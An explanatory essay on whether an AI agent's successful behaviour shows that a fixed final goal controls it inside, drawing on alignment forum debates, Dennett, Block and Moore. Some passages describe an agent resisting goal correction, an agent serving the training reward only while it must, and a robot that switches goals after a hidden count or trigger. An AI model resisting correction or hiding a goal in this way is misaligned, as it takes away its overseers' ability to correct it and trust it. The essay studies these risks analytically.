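# Behaviour and inductive bias as evidence for how an agent is controlled inside

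## The fixed-goal claim and the concepts needed to state it

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, often over many steps. It might play a game, steer a robot or carry out an office task. It is much easier to observe what an agent does than to find out how it chooses. Some writers on AI risk nevertheless expect that very capable future agents will each have a single goal that never changes and directs all their abilities. Others see no good reason to expect this, and point out that humans don't seem to work that way.

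A fixed goal would explain why an agent has done well in every situation in which it has been observed. So might a large stock of habits, or several goals that happen to favour the same actions in those situations. The agent's success is therefore not enough to conclude that a fixed goal controls it. We need a few terms, most of them from machine learning, to explain how these possibilities differ and what kind of evidence could distinguish them.

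### Terms

A woman drives to the same office every weekday. Her *policy* is the function from what she has observed to what she does, or to the probabilities of her possible actions if she doesn't always act the same way after observing the same things. For example, she turns left at the church and stops at red lights. The policy also covers situations she has never faced, so nobody can learn all of it from a record of her trips.

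*Training* is the process that shaped the policy. The driver's training consisted of trying several routes and dropping the ones that made her late. Engineers train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers, in a roughly similar way. They run it on examples or tasks, score the results, and use the score to adjust the numbers slightly, usually by gradient descent. When the score is a reward for actions, they call this reinforcement learning.

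A weekday with open roads is *in distribution* for the driver because she learned on days like it, while the morning the bridge closes is *out of distribution*. The boundary is vague because every day differs in some detail from all earlier days, so saying that an agent behaves well in distribution means little without specifying which situations the distribution includes.

People in this debate use the word "architecture" for two different things. One is the *network architecture*, the layout that engineers design, which includes how many layers the network has, what connects to what, and whether results feed back in. The other is the *control structure*, which is what people mean by a "goal-directed architecture". It is how the parts of the finished agent jointly select its actions, including what (if anything) is in overall control. Two firms could rent identical floors of an office building,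 yet the founder might decide everything in one while the department heads negotiate in the other. The floor plan makes some arrangements easier than others, but you couldn't tell from it how either firm makes decisions. Designers of neural networks mostly don't choose the control structure; training produces it within the layout they chose.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process settle on one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Suppose a teacher shows a pupil the numbers 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next one. A pupil who doubles each time answers 16, while one who adds 2, then 4, then 6 answers 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so something about the pupil must determine which one they use. The teacher may expect 16 before hearing the answer. That expectation is an *observer's prior*, which is a fact about the teacher and can be wrong about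 this pupil.

### The wrapper structure

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, posted on 17 June, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) used the name "wrapper-minds" for agents controlled by a fixed goal. In an earlier post, nostalgebraist had asked why so much writing on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) takes for granted a particular set of assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.

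On these assumptions, such a system has one final goal, which is a fixed part of the system and which none of its internal processes can change. Its outermost loop, which contains all its other processes, is an optimisation process aimed at that goal. This loop selects which of the system's abilities to use at any moment and how to use them. An agent that fits this description has the *wrapper structure*.

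The abilities inside the wrapper may do a lot of optimising themselves. A system that plays chess well does so because it has a routine that searches for winning moves, and a final goal of making as many paperclips as possible would not help it find them. The same is true of broader abilities, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what other people think. The wrapper determines what the agent uses its abilities for, but does not explain why it is good at any particular task. nostalgebraist asked why we should expect capable agents to have this extra layer.

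The complaint was about whether an agent's preferences stay fixed, which is easy to confuse with whether they are consistent. Earlier writers had argued over whether an advanced agent would have consistent preferences, the kind that a *utility function* (a rule that gives every outcome a score) can represent. One could grant that an agent's preferences are perfectly consistent at a given time and still ask why they must stay the same.

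The ability to plan does not imply a wrapper either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had described human intelligence as tracing consequences across domains. For example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings in prize money, which pays for a car to fetch the milk. nostalgebraist agreed that people reason like this, but replied that they have no outermost loop that applies the same reasoning to their whole lives in pursuit of one unchanging goal. The driver can work out a detour on a map, but she can also decide to look for another job and use the same skill to find her way there.

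In the original list, nostalgebraist described the outermost loop, added that perhaps the AI merely behaves "just as though this were true", and then said in a footnote that the caveat would not appear again. The caveat deserves more attention than that, because it allows two readings of the claim. The claim may be that the agent contains a loop of this kind, which is a claim about structure, or only that the agent acts, over some set of situations, as an agent with such a loop would act, whatever goes on inside, which is a claim about behaviour.

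The behavioural version is easier to establish, perhaps too easy. Charlie Steiner observed in a comment under nostalgebraist's second post that an agent programmed to change its aims over time is still equivalent to one with some fixed goal. For example, an agent that collects stamps until Friday and coins afterwards also has the single goal of collecting stamps until Friday and then coins. If any pattern of behaviour counts, the claim rules out almost nothing. The structural version does exclude an agent whose learning or reflection can affect its own final goal, and that was the feature that worried nostalgebraist.

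Even the structural version leaves hard cases. Under the same post, a commenter named Darcey imagined a paperclip maximiser whose makers don't define a paperclip but tell it to learn from people what one is. It learns that paperclips hold sheets of paper together, so it keeps both people and paper in existence. When people start to clip thicker stacks, it makes bigger clips. Darcey asked whether this machine counts as a wrapper-mind. Under the definition, it does only if nothing it learns can lead it to revise or drop the instruction to find out what people mean and then maximise that. In that case, its fixed goal happens to refer to something outside the machine. The example doesn't specify whether the instruction can change, and the machine could make the same clips either way.

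### Structure and goal content

Discussions of fixed goals tend to merge the question of how an agent organises its motivation with the question of what that motivation is for. A later exchange separated the two. Ruthenis disagreed with nostalgebraist in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, arguing that training on sufficiently varied tasks pushes an agent towards explicit, single-minded pursuit of whatever the training rewards (call it R). A commenter replied that this argument conflates the two questions.

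The commenter listed some of the ways the agent might be organised. It could be a wrapper-mind, a reflex agent that responds directly to what it observes, a bundle of competing control loops, or a hierarchy of smaller agents. Separately, the agent might pursue R itself, one thing that happened to correlate with R during training, or several such things. What an agent pursues is its *goal content*. Knowing its control structure doesn't tell us what that is, since an agent with a perfect wrapper structure could still pursue the wrong thing.

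The driver's case has both questions in it. Perhaps she follows a chain of learned turns, or perhaps she steers by a destination and works out the turns from that. If she steers by a destination, it may be the office, or it may be the café next door, where she has breakfast before work. On an ordinary weekday all of these drivers take the same road. The closed bridge would separate the driver who follows turns from the one who steers by a destination, while it would take an office move to another part of town to find out which destination it was. (None of this would make her a wrapper-mind. A person can steer by a destination this morning without having a final goal that governs everything else she does.)

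The commenter used a case of this kind to argue against inferring an agent's goal from its success in training. A clever enough wrapper-mind that cares about some correlate of R can get through selection as well as an agent that cares about R, so selecting on performance does not favour either one. Ruthenis answered that such an agent would work out what R is and act on it, and so would in effect pursue R. It would stop doing so only in some set of unfamiliar situations, and that set would shrink as the training grew more varied. The commenter thought this conceded the point, because an agent that serves R only for as long as it needs to is still pursuing something else, and its behaviour would reveal this in those unfamiliar situations.

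The commenter's more general point was that many profiles of behaviour out of distribution are compatible with the same behaviour in distribution. Let *D* be the set of situations in which someone has observed the agent. Two policies π₁ and π₂ may satisfy π₁(*s*) = π₂(*s*) for every situation *s* in *D* and differ everywhere else, in which case no record from *D* can distinguish them. If *D* leaves out only ten situations, with two possible actions in each, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies agree with the record, and policies that act by chance add more. Determining how the agent would behave outside *D* therefore requires something besides the record, and the commenter named two candidates, the agent's structure and the inductive biases of the process that produced it.

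Could one not simply train the agent on everything? The commenter had three objections to that. It avoids the problem of how an agent generalises and does nothing to solve it. The space of unfamiliar situations is practically unbounded, and at any point in training the agent has had feedback on only a tiny region of it. And to cover even the situations that will really come up, the designers would have to foresee where a capable AI might take things, which pits their cleverness against the AI's. The first two seem to me-

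rit more weight than the third, which applies only to agents able to outwit their designers.

Ruthenis also offered to recast the argument as one about behaviour, but could not see how an agent could stay reliably aimed at R across very varied situations unless its outermost loop aimed at R. If so, the claim about behaviour would turn out to be a claim about structure. Most of the disagreement is about this step from behaviour to structure. The commenter wanted a separate argument for it, and Ruthenis later accepted that the part of an agent that devises new responses to new situations might be a fixed wrapper, might emerge from many interacting parts, or might be something more convoluted.

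Inductive bias does not easily resolve the difficulty. A similar problem arises in cognitive science, where some models treat a human learner as weighing logical formulas or small programs against evidence. The success of these models has led researchers to conclude that people think in a "language of thought" with similarly discrete, combinable parts. *On the hazards of relating representations and inductive biases* (2023) rejects that conclusion, arguing that the biases belong to a description of the problem a learner solves, while the representations belong to a description of how the learner solves it. If this objection is right, it also applies to artificial agents, and proof that training favours the behaviour a fixed goal would produce would not by itself establish that training builds a fixed goal.

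### Why the participants care

An agent that judges possible futures by its present goal will usually rate a future low if somebody has changed that goal in it, because its altered self would work for something else. It therefore has a reason to resist correction. nostalgebraist accepted this argument but noted that it assumes an agent that already has the wrapper structure, so it cannot explain where that structure would come from.

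Persuasion would not change a wrapper-mind's goal any more than correction would. As nostalgebraist describes it, the goal sits in something like a protected region of memory that takes no part in thought. A child who loves spaceships at eight may grow into an engineer and then a physicist with quite different interests. A wrapper-mind would acquire all of the adult's powers but keep using them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship, even after seeing how confused that idea was. An AGI more like a person might be unsure about morality and open to argument. nostalgebraist thought that such an AGI could still displace humanity from its dominant position, which would be bad, but that a wrapper-mind would be far worse, because a powerful optimiser tends to push things to extremes and a nearly right goal would not be good enough. nostalgebraist therefore proposed a change in priorities,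 to find out whether people can avoid building wrapper-minds at all before asking how to give one the right goal.

Donald Hobson, commenting under the post, doubted that giving up the fixed goal would help much. A paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus in a hat has a changeable goal, yet no one could reason with it. He thought that the vast majority of agents with changeable goals are like this, and that only a tiny subset revise their goals in response to observations and moral arguments as humans do. The example shows that a changeable goal is not enough to make an agent persuadable. His estimate of how rare persuadable agents are is weaker evidence, because it is based on a count of possible agents, and training does not pick among them at random.

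Vladimir Nesov raised a different doubt in the same discussion. Even if the first AGIs lack the wrapper structure, they might later build agents that have it or become such agents themselves, and Nesov saw this as the real disagreement. On this view, a wrapper-mind with the right goal would even be good, since it would pursue that goal more effectively than anything else could. Evidence about how an agent works today would then answer only part of the safety question, which would also depend on what that agent is likely to build or become.

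## What a claim about internal control says beyond behaviour

Someone who says that an agent "maximises paperclips" could be making at least three claims. The weakest, the descriptive claim, is that the agent's choices fit some description on which it maximises something. The stronger predictive claim is that the best way to predict the agent is to assume that it wants paperclips. The causal claim, the strongest of the three, is that something inside the agent represents paperclips as the goal and that this representation causes its choices. The claim that an agent has the wrapper structure adds that the goal sits in an outermost loop and stays fixed there. People sometimes argue for the descriptive claim and then draw conclusions that need the causal one.

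### Every policy maximises something

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can take it from an apple to a cherry to a banana and back to the apple, leaving it three pennies poorer. This is the simplest of the *coherence arguments*. A related theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy certain conditions, it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some readers concluded that a very capable agent must pursue a goal, because it would not let a trader exploit it in this way.

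Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected that last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

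The first premise has a short proof. Let π be any deterministic policy. A complete history *h* is everything the agent observes and does, in order. Let *H*(π) be the set of histories in which every action is the one π selects given what came before, and let *U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is in *H*(π) and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π always produces a history in *H*(π), so it scores 1 whatever its surroundings do, and no agent can score more than 1. So π maximises expected utility under *U*, and π could be any deterministic policy.

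(It matters that the score goes to the whole history. Another version gives the agent 1 point at every step at which it does what π would do, and adds up the points. If π switches the agent off at step three, following it earns 3 points, while an agent that refuses to switch off loses one point and can then earn many more by doing what π would do from there on.)

Suppose a robot's motors twitch according to a stored list of random numbers. The robot maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches, and it still scores 1 if it falls downstairs and breaks. Nobody would say that the robot wants anything, and nobody can exploit it, because it has no preferences. The collector who switched from stamps to coins on Friday was a milder case of the same problem. In both cases, we have to know the policy before we can write down the utility function, so the function gives us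 no new predictions.

The theorem provides a compact way to record choices. With 10 possible outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between, but if the preferences contain no cycles, a ranking of the 10 outcomes records all 45 choices. When the options include gambles over those outcomes, there are infinitely many choices, and the theorem shows that 10 numbers, one per outcome, are still enough. It doesn't restrict what the numbers can be.

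The descriptive claim regains some content if we restrict what the utility may depend on. If it depends only on which fruit the agent holds, the circular trader's victim would need *U*(cherry) > *U*(apple), *U*(banana) > *U*(cherry) and *U*(apple) > *U*(banana), which no three numbers satisfy. If the utility may also depend on money, a function can fit the three paid swaps, but only if the agent prefers having an apple and three fewer pennies to having an apple and all its original money. We exclude that by assuming that the agent doesn't dislike money. The claim's content therefore comes mostly from assumptions about what the agent cares about, which coherence alone doesn't supply.

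Restricting utility to snapshots of the world also leaves out preferences that matter, such as a chess player's wish to win without cheating, which depends on how the final position came about. We could instead allow simple utilities over histories, such as the number of paperclips ever made or whether the agent kept its promise. Requiring simplicity excludes the twitching robot, because no short formula specifies its random list.

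Training might give one reason to expect a capable agent's utility to be of the restricted kind. If engineers score an agent on results, running in circles lowers its score, and training will tend to remove the habit. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't prove that an agent will be goal-directed. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force would make an agent behave more like something with a goal, but it would not determine what sort of mechanism produces the behaviour.

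### Goals as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) took ordinary talk of beliefs and desires to be about the predictive claim. He described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you start with its physical make-up and apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

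The strategy works on people and most other mammals, and Dennett thought it works even on clams. He also applied it to a chess computer, which on this reading won't take your knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose a rook. On his account, any system for which the strategy gives many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense, and we don't have to find anything further inside it.

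One could object that a useful fiction also predicts well. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered with a set of pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all as alternating black and white bars, each ten dots wide, with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and then list the few dots that break the pattern. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

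This test also shows what is wrong with the history-utility. Like the dot-by-dot list, it takes as much room to write down as the policy it was meant to explain, and a goal should take less. Suppose a town has 900 junctions, and the driver from the earlier examples can turn left or right at each one. Listing her turns takes 900 bits. If the rule "take the shortest road to the office" correctly predicts her turn at all but ten junctions, an observer with a map needs only the rule and the ten exceptions. Naming one junction out of 900 takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so the exceptions take about 100 bits. The map also takes bits to describe, but the observer can reuse it for every other driver in town.

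Someone might grant all this and still ask whether the driver *really* has the goal. A Dennettian would probably answer that there is nothing more to having one. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by sawing the chair open, but the concept is useful in physics because it sums up real forces. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Dennett held that observers can find the pattern in what the agent does, whereas Jerry Fodor expected it to be a pattern of structures in the brain, written in a language of thought.

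On this view, knowing the whole mechanism wouldn't make the pattern disappear either. In an example from *The intentional stance*, Martians predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They still miss something real if they don't see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market.

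This is a reasonable answer to whether an agent "really" wants paperclips, but a poor answer to whether the wanting sits in a fixed outermost loop, which is a question about design. An alarm clock may run on a spring or a battery, and you can predict it without knowing which, but the difference matters when the battery runs out. Dennett himself pointed out that you need the physical stance to predict a clock full of liquid helium. A goal that compresses an agent's behaviour over the observed situations *D* may likewise fail to predict its behaviour outside *D*. Several goals may also compress the observed behaviour about equally well, particularly if the observer can compensate for a different goal by changing the assumption about how competently the agent pursues it.

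### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that two systems could agree in everything they would do and still differ in a way that matters. The machine holds a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in that time, so a large, clever team with enough funding could in principle go through them all and keep the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine stores these strings. When the interrogator types a sentence A, it picks at random a stored string that starts with A and types the second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds a string that starts with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

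The machine would reply sensibly whatever anybody typed. Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He was happy to grant intelligence to Martians with mental mechanisms quite different from ours, but held that some ways of producing the behaviour, such as this machine's, don't count. He thought the point applied beyond conversation too. If a robot's senses have finite resolution, only finitely many sequences of input can reach it in a given time, and a table could hold a response to each.

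*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its processing. However we use the word "intelligent", the table can match a wrapper-mind's behaviour without sharing its internal control. If we fill the table with the actions that a wrapper-mind would take after every sequence of observations it could have in an hour, the table and the wrapper-mind are behaviourally equivalent over that hour, but the table contains no loop that pursues a goal.

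The table would have to be enormous. Block took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed (arbitrarily, as he said) that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or storing the strings as a tree so that shared openings appear only once, but he admitted that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

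Block needs only a logically possible table, but a claim about agents that someone might build has to account for physical limits. No physical network has room for 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, so an agent that acts sensibly over so wide a range must work out much of what it does from something smaller. We can therefore infer something about its internal structure from its behaviour, and Scott Garrabrant's question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure is much more interesting once we limit the agent's size. But the limit rules out only the table, since a network could still hold a few thousand heuristics, a planner with a fixed goal, or several planners with different goals.

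Block considered an attempt to save the behavioural definition by requiring that an intelligent system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He answered that anyone who adds this requirement concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system.

Another objection is that intelligent behaviour always does point to intelligent processing, though that processing may have taken place earlier and somewhere else. If the machine makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of it first. Block himself compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that his brilliant moves are not his own. Block agreed that the machine only echoes its programmers, but added in a note that a table that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. In his view,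 the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, whatever the table's origin.

The objection is more useful when applied to trained agents. Training is a search for network settings that score well, so a trained agent's clever behaviour may reflect that search. Further evidence is needed to show that the agent itself searches.

### Learned optimisers and borrowed planners

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, so successful behaviour alone doesn't meet it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the optimising. A *learned optimiser* ("mesa-optimizer"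 in the paper) is an optimiser produced by another optimisation process, such as training.

A learned optimiser need not have the wrapper structure. A network containing a search for good chess moves that runs only when it is shown a board would count as a learned optimiser, even if another objective replaced that one after a few seconds. Finding internal search in a trained network would therefore establish at most part of the wrapper claim.

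A planner can also have no goal of its own. A car's navigation system finds good routes to whatever destination someone enters. The driver's skill with maps is similar, because some other process chooses her destination. We would have to know how that process works before we could say whether she has a fixed final goal.

### Four test cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler off when, as Dennett put it, it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. The intentional stance saves very little here, because "the switch opens at 20 degrees" is just as short. But the position of the dial does represent a target and does cause the thermostat's behaviour. If you turn it to 18, the room cools. The causal claim is therefore loosely true of a thermostat, though the device doesn't compare possible actions and isn't an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. Its target is also safe from interference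 by other capabilities, but only because it has no other capabilities. The wrapper claim is informative only about agents that have abilities for the loop to direct and that might otherwise have changed the goal.

A conventional chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it finds and plays the move that leads to the best one. This is internal search with an explicit objective, though it isn't a *learned* optimiser if programmers wrote the search. The engine is close to a small wrapper, since the search uses all the other routines and none of them can change what it searches for. An observer can usually predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win. But the engine represents a score, which might be as crude as a count of the pieces on each side. If taking a pawn leads to disaster ten moves later, beyond the depth of its search, an engine with that score takes the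 pawn. The predictive claim that it wants to win is then wrong about the move, while the causal claim that it maximises the score is right.

A driver sets out for the swimming pool one Saturday, starts thinking about something else, and ends up outside her office. When she notices where she is, she turns round. For twenty minutes she had chosen her turns by habit, without comparing where they would lead. She was able to plan the whole time, and did so as soon as something prompted her. Anybody who had only a record of her turns on the way to the office would wrongly conclude that she was trying to get to work. That drive tells us almost nothing about what, if anything, is in overall control of her.

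The last case is a warehouse robot that plans routes to whatever shelf is written in a certain part of its memory. While it is planning, it meets the 2019 definition of an optimiser. If a human dispatcher overwrites that part of memory every few minutes, this doesn't settle whether the robot has a wrapper. The definition of a wrapper concerns changes made by the robot's own processes, and a wrapper-mind could let the dispatcher decide for as long as obeying served its final goal. The shelves could instead be chosen by a module of the robot. If the module picks whichever shelf will get the most orders out by evening, and nothing in the robot can change that aim, then the robot has a fixed goal, located in the module rather than in the memory that names the shelf. If what the robot learns from the warehouse staff can change the module's aim, and no fixed goal governs those changes, the wrapper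 claim is false.

### Which internal change would alter which behaviour

We can use the robot example to state the question more exactly. Let *g*ₜ be whatever in the agent represents its goal at time *t*, *c*ₜ everything else it knows and can do, and *o*ₜ what it observes. Its action is a function of all three, *a*ₜ = *F*(*o*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *g*ₜ). In an agent with the wrapper structure, *g*ₜ₊₁ = *g*ₜ whatever *c* and *o* are, and *g* determines how the agent uses everything in *c*. In an agent open to persuasion, *g*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*g*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *R* is how it revises its goals, so a change in what it knows can change what it pursues. We could always call *R* itself the agent's "fixed goal", but that would repeat the history-utility trick. The wrapper claim has content only if the thing that stays fixed is what an outermost process uses to choose between results.

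Suppose an engineer replaced a paperclip-making agent's representation of paperclips with one of staples and changed nothing else. If the agent is a wrapper-mind, it should then pursue staples in everything it does, including in situations it has never met, and it should negotiate, plan and do chemistry as well as before. If the agent consists of many heuristics, no single replacement would have this effect, because changing one heuristic changes the response to one kind of situation. Editing an entry in the look-up table has an even smaller effect, since it changes one reply at one point in one conversation. Two agents can therefore act identically over *D* and still respond quite differently to a change inside them.

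This test is separate from the question of whether the agent thinks. Block also imagined a robot that computes what you would do from a complete description of your psychology, and he doubted that it would be thinking. But if we changed the goals in that description, the robot would behave as you would if you had those goals, so it does use a represented goal to control its behaviour.

The opposite change leaves the goal alone and adds to what the agent knows, for example by teaching it moral philosophy. If ordinary learning or reflection then changes the agent's final goal, the wrapper claim is false of that agent, however single-mindedly it behaved before. An engineer could also disable the supposed outermost loop. If the agent carries on much as before, with all its abilities still working towards the same end, the loop wasn't directing them.

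These experiments are hard to carry out. In a trained network, the numbers that represent a goal may also serve other functions, so changing them can damage the agent's skills as well. If an attempt to swap the goal fails, the agent may have no such goal, or the engineer may have looked in the wrong part of the network. A successful swap is better evidence, since it shows that a represented goal was directing the behaviour that changed. It doesn't rule out that some process in the agent could have rewritten that goal if given the right argument.

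## How different control structures can behave identically

Engineers can rarely swap a trained agent's goal and watch what happens, so most evidence about agents comes from what they do. The easiest way to see how much this evidence leaves undetermined is to invent a case small enough for us to count every policy.

A courier robot carries parcels through a warehouse. It can meet 12 situations, and in each it can go north, east, south or west. In situations 1 to 8, it stands at one of eight junctions on an ordinary day. The parcels go to the green door, which has a lamp beside it. The robot's makers train it on these eight situations until it takes the shortest way to the green door from every junction, which they consider the ideal policy.

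The robot doesn't encounter the other four situations in training. They all occur at the main junction, where the green door is to the north and the blue door is to the west. In situation 9, somebody has moved the lamp to the blue door. In situation 10, a pallet blocks the north corridor, so the best way to the green door is east. In situation 11, a message tells the robot to deliver to the blue door. In situation 12, the lamp is at the blue door and the pallet is in the north corridor.

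### Counting the policies

A deterministic policy for this robot is a list of 12 actions, so there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 of them. Success in training fixes eight of the actions and leaves four free. Exactly 4⁴ = 256 policies therefore match the ideal one on the eight situations. (If the robot may also act by chance, there are infinitely many.)

Training has ruled out all but one in every 65,536 policies, leaving 256. Of these, 64 go north in situation 9, 64 go east, 64 go south and 64 go west. An observer who started out thinking every policy equally likely would still think all four directions equally likely there, even after watching the robot succeed eight times. Anyone who expects it to go north is relying on something besides the robot's record, perhaps a prior belief that simple patterns continue or some knowledge of how training works.

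One of the 256 policies goes south in all four new situations, as the robot's makers want. We can't infer from the count how likely training is to produce that policy, so the chance need not be one in 256.

### Five robots that pass the same training

Each policy can also come from many different mechanisms. Consider five robots that all make the right choice in situations 1 to 8.

The green-door planner has a map, the fixed goal of reaching the green door, and a routine that finds the shortest open route. The lamp planner has the same map and routine, but its fixed goal is to reach whichever door the lamp is beside. The habit robot has no map. It has eight heuristics, one for each junction, such as "at the main junction, go north", and it doesn't react to lamps, pallets or messages. The replaceable-goal planner starts with the goal of reaching the green door, but a message can change the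 goal to another door. An engineer made the table robot by running the green-door planner in all 12 situations, listing what it did in each, and building a machine that looks up its situation in that list.

| Robot | Lamp moved (9) | Corridor blocked (10) | Message sent (11) | Lamp moved and corridor blocked (12) | Change that separates it from the green-door planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-door planner | north | east | north | east | (the standard) |
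| Lamp planner | west | east | north | west | lamp moved |
| Habit robot | north | north, into the pallet | north | north, into the pallet | corridor blocked |
| Replaceable-goal planner | north | east | west | east | message sent |
| Table robot | north | east | north | east | none |

The five robots follow only four of the 256 policies, and situations 11 and 12 are enough to tell those four apart. In situation 12, the green-door planner goes east, the lamp planner goes west and the habit robot goes north. The replaceable-goal planner also goes east, and only its response to the message distinguishes it from the green-door planner.

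Getting round the pallet does not prove that a robot plans. If the habit robot had one more heuristic, "if a pallet blocks the north corridor, go east", it would match the green-door planner in all 12 situations and still have no map.

Turning west after the message also doesn't prove that the robot's final goal has changed. A robot with the fixed goal "reach the door named in the latest message, or the green door if there has been none" would do the same. The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an even simpler agent with this ambiguity. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another button until the outsider flips the switch back. We could say that it wants to press the first button and the outsider sometimes overrides it, or that it wants to press whichever button the switch selects.

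### Agreement in distribution and agreement everywhere

The lamp planner agrees with the green-door planner only in distribution, so a new situation can distinguish them. The table robot and the green-door planner have the same policy in all 12 situations they can encounter, so repeating the tests would not distinguish them.

Robots with the same goal can also behave identically in familiar situations but differently in new ones, for example if their maps differ in a corridor that neither has used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that two internal models can fit the same observations but favour different choices after an intervention.

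Whether the two robots always behave identically depends on which situations are included. If a second pallet blocks the east corridor as well, the green-door planner looks for a third route, while the table robot has no entry for that situation. The engineer could have added one in advance, but covering every combination of 60 corridors, each open or blocked, would take 2⁶⁰ entries, which is more than 10¹⁸. Block's look-up machine has the same problem. A small robot that can handle any of these combinations can't be storing an answer for each one.

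We might also tell the two robots apart by timing them, since a search takes longer than a look-up. But that adds response times to the behaviour we are comparing, and the engineer could make the table robot wait before it moves.

If you only care where the parcels go in these 12 situations, it doesn't matter which of the two robots you have, but it does if you later want to send the parcels to the blue door. The planner would then need one new goal, while the table might need up to 12 new entries.

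### Machines with memory

Each of the 12 situations so far has included everything that affects the robot's choice. A robot with memory is harder to test, because the tester may not know what it remembers. Edward Moore studied this problem in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). His machines are deterministic and have a finite number of internal states. A tester feeds inputs to a sealed machine, reads its outputs, and tries to work out what is inside.

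Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if nothing else is known about it. For any such experiment, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. This holds even if the tester has several copies of the machine and tries different inputs on each.

A robot with a counter could act like the green-door planner for its first 1,000 deliveries and then take everything to the blue door. A test of 1,000 deliveries can't distinguish it from the planner. A test of 1,001 would, but a robot whose counter runs to 1,001 would pass that test too.

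A longer count needs more memory, so it helps to know how much memory the machine has. Moore showed that a tester who knows a limit on the number of states can identify the machine, provided that the machine can get from any state to any other and has no duplicate states, which no test could tell apart. The first condition excludes permanent changes. If a message permanently replaced a robot's goal, a tester with only one robot could not go back and run other tests on the original goal.

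The limit matters because it puts a ceiling on the length of the test that tells two machines apart. Suppose the two have *n* states between them. Sort the states into groups, so that two states share a group if they give the same outputs in every test of *k* steps. Adding a step to the tests either splits a group or splits nothing, and once it splits nothing, no longer test ever will. If the machines differ at all, one step yields at least two groups, and there can never be more than *n*, so *n* − 1 steps are enough. (In Moore's machines the output depends on the state alone. A robot reacts to what it sees as well, but the same reasoning applies.)

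A short test may still be hard to find. Suppose a robot switches to the blue door after it meets situations 3, 7, 1, 12 and 5 in exactly that order. It only has to remember how much of the sequence it has just seen, which takes six states and fits in three two-valued memory cells. The green-door planner remembers nothing between deliveries, so it has one state. With seven states between them, six steps are enough to tell the two apart: the five situations in the sequence and one more delivery. But there are 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences of five situations, and a tester who doesn't know the right one may have to try nearly all of them.

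Even if the tester succeeded completely, they would learn only how the machine's outputs depend on its inputs and on what came before, not how the machine is controlled inside. Described this way, the green-door planner and the table robot are the same single-state machine.

### Many rewards for one policy

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out an agent's goal from its choices. They represent the goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a score to each state of the world or each action. They start with a known policy and infer the rewards, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where designers supply the rewards and the system looks for a good policy.

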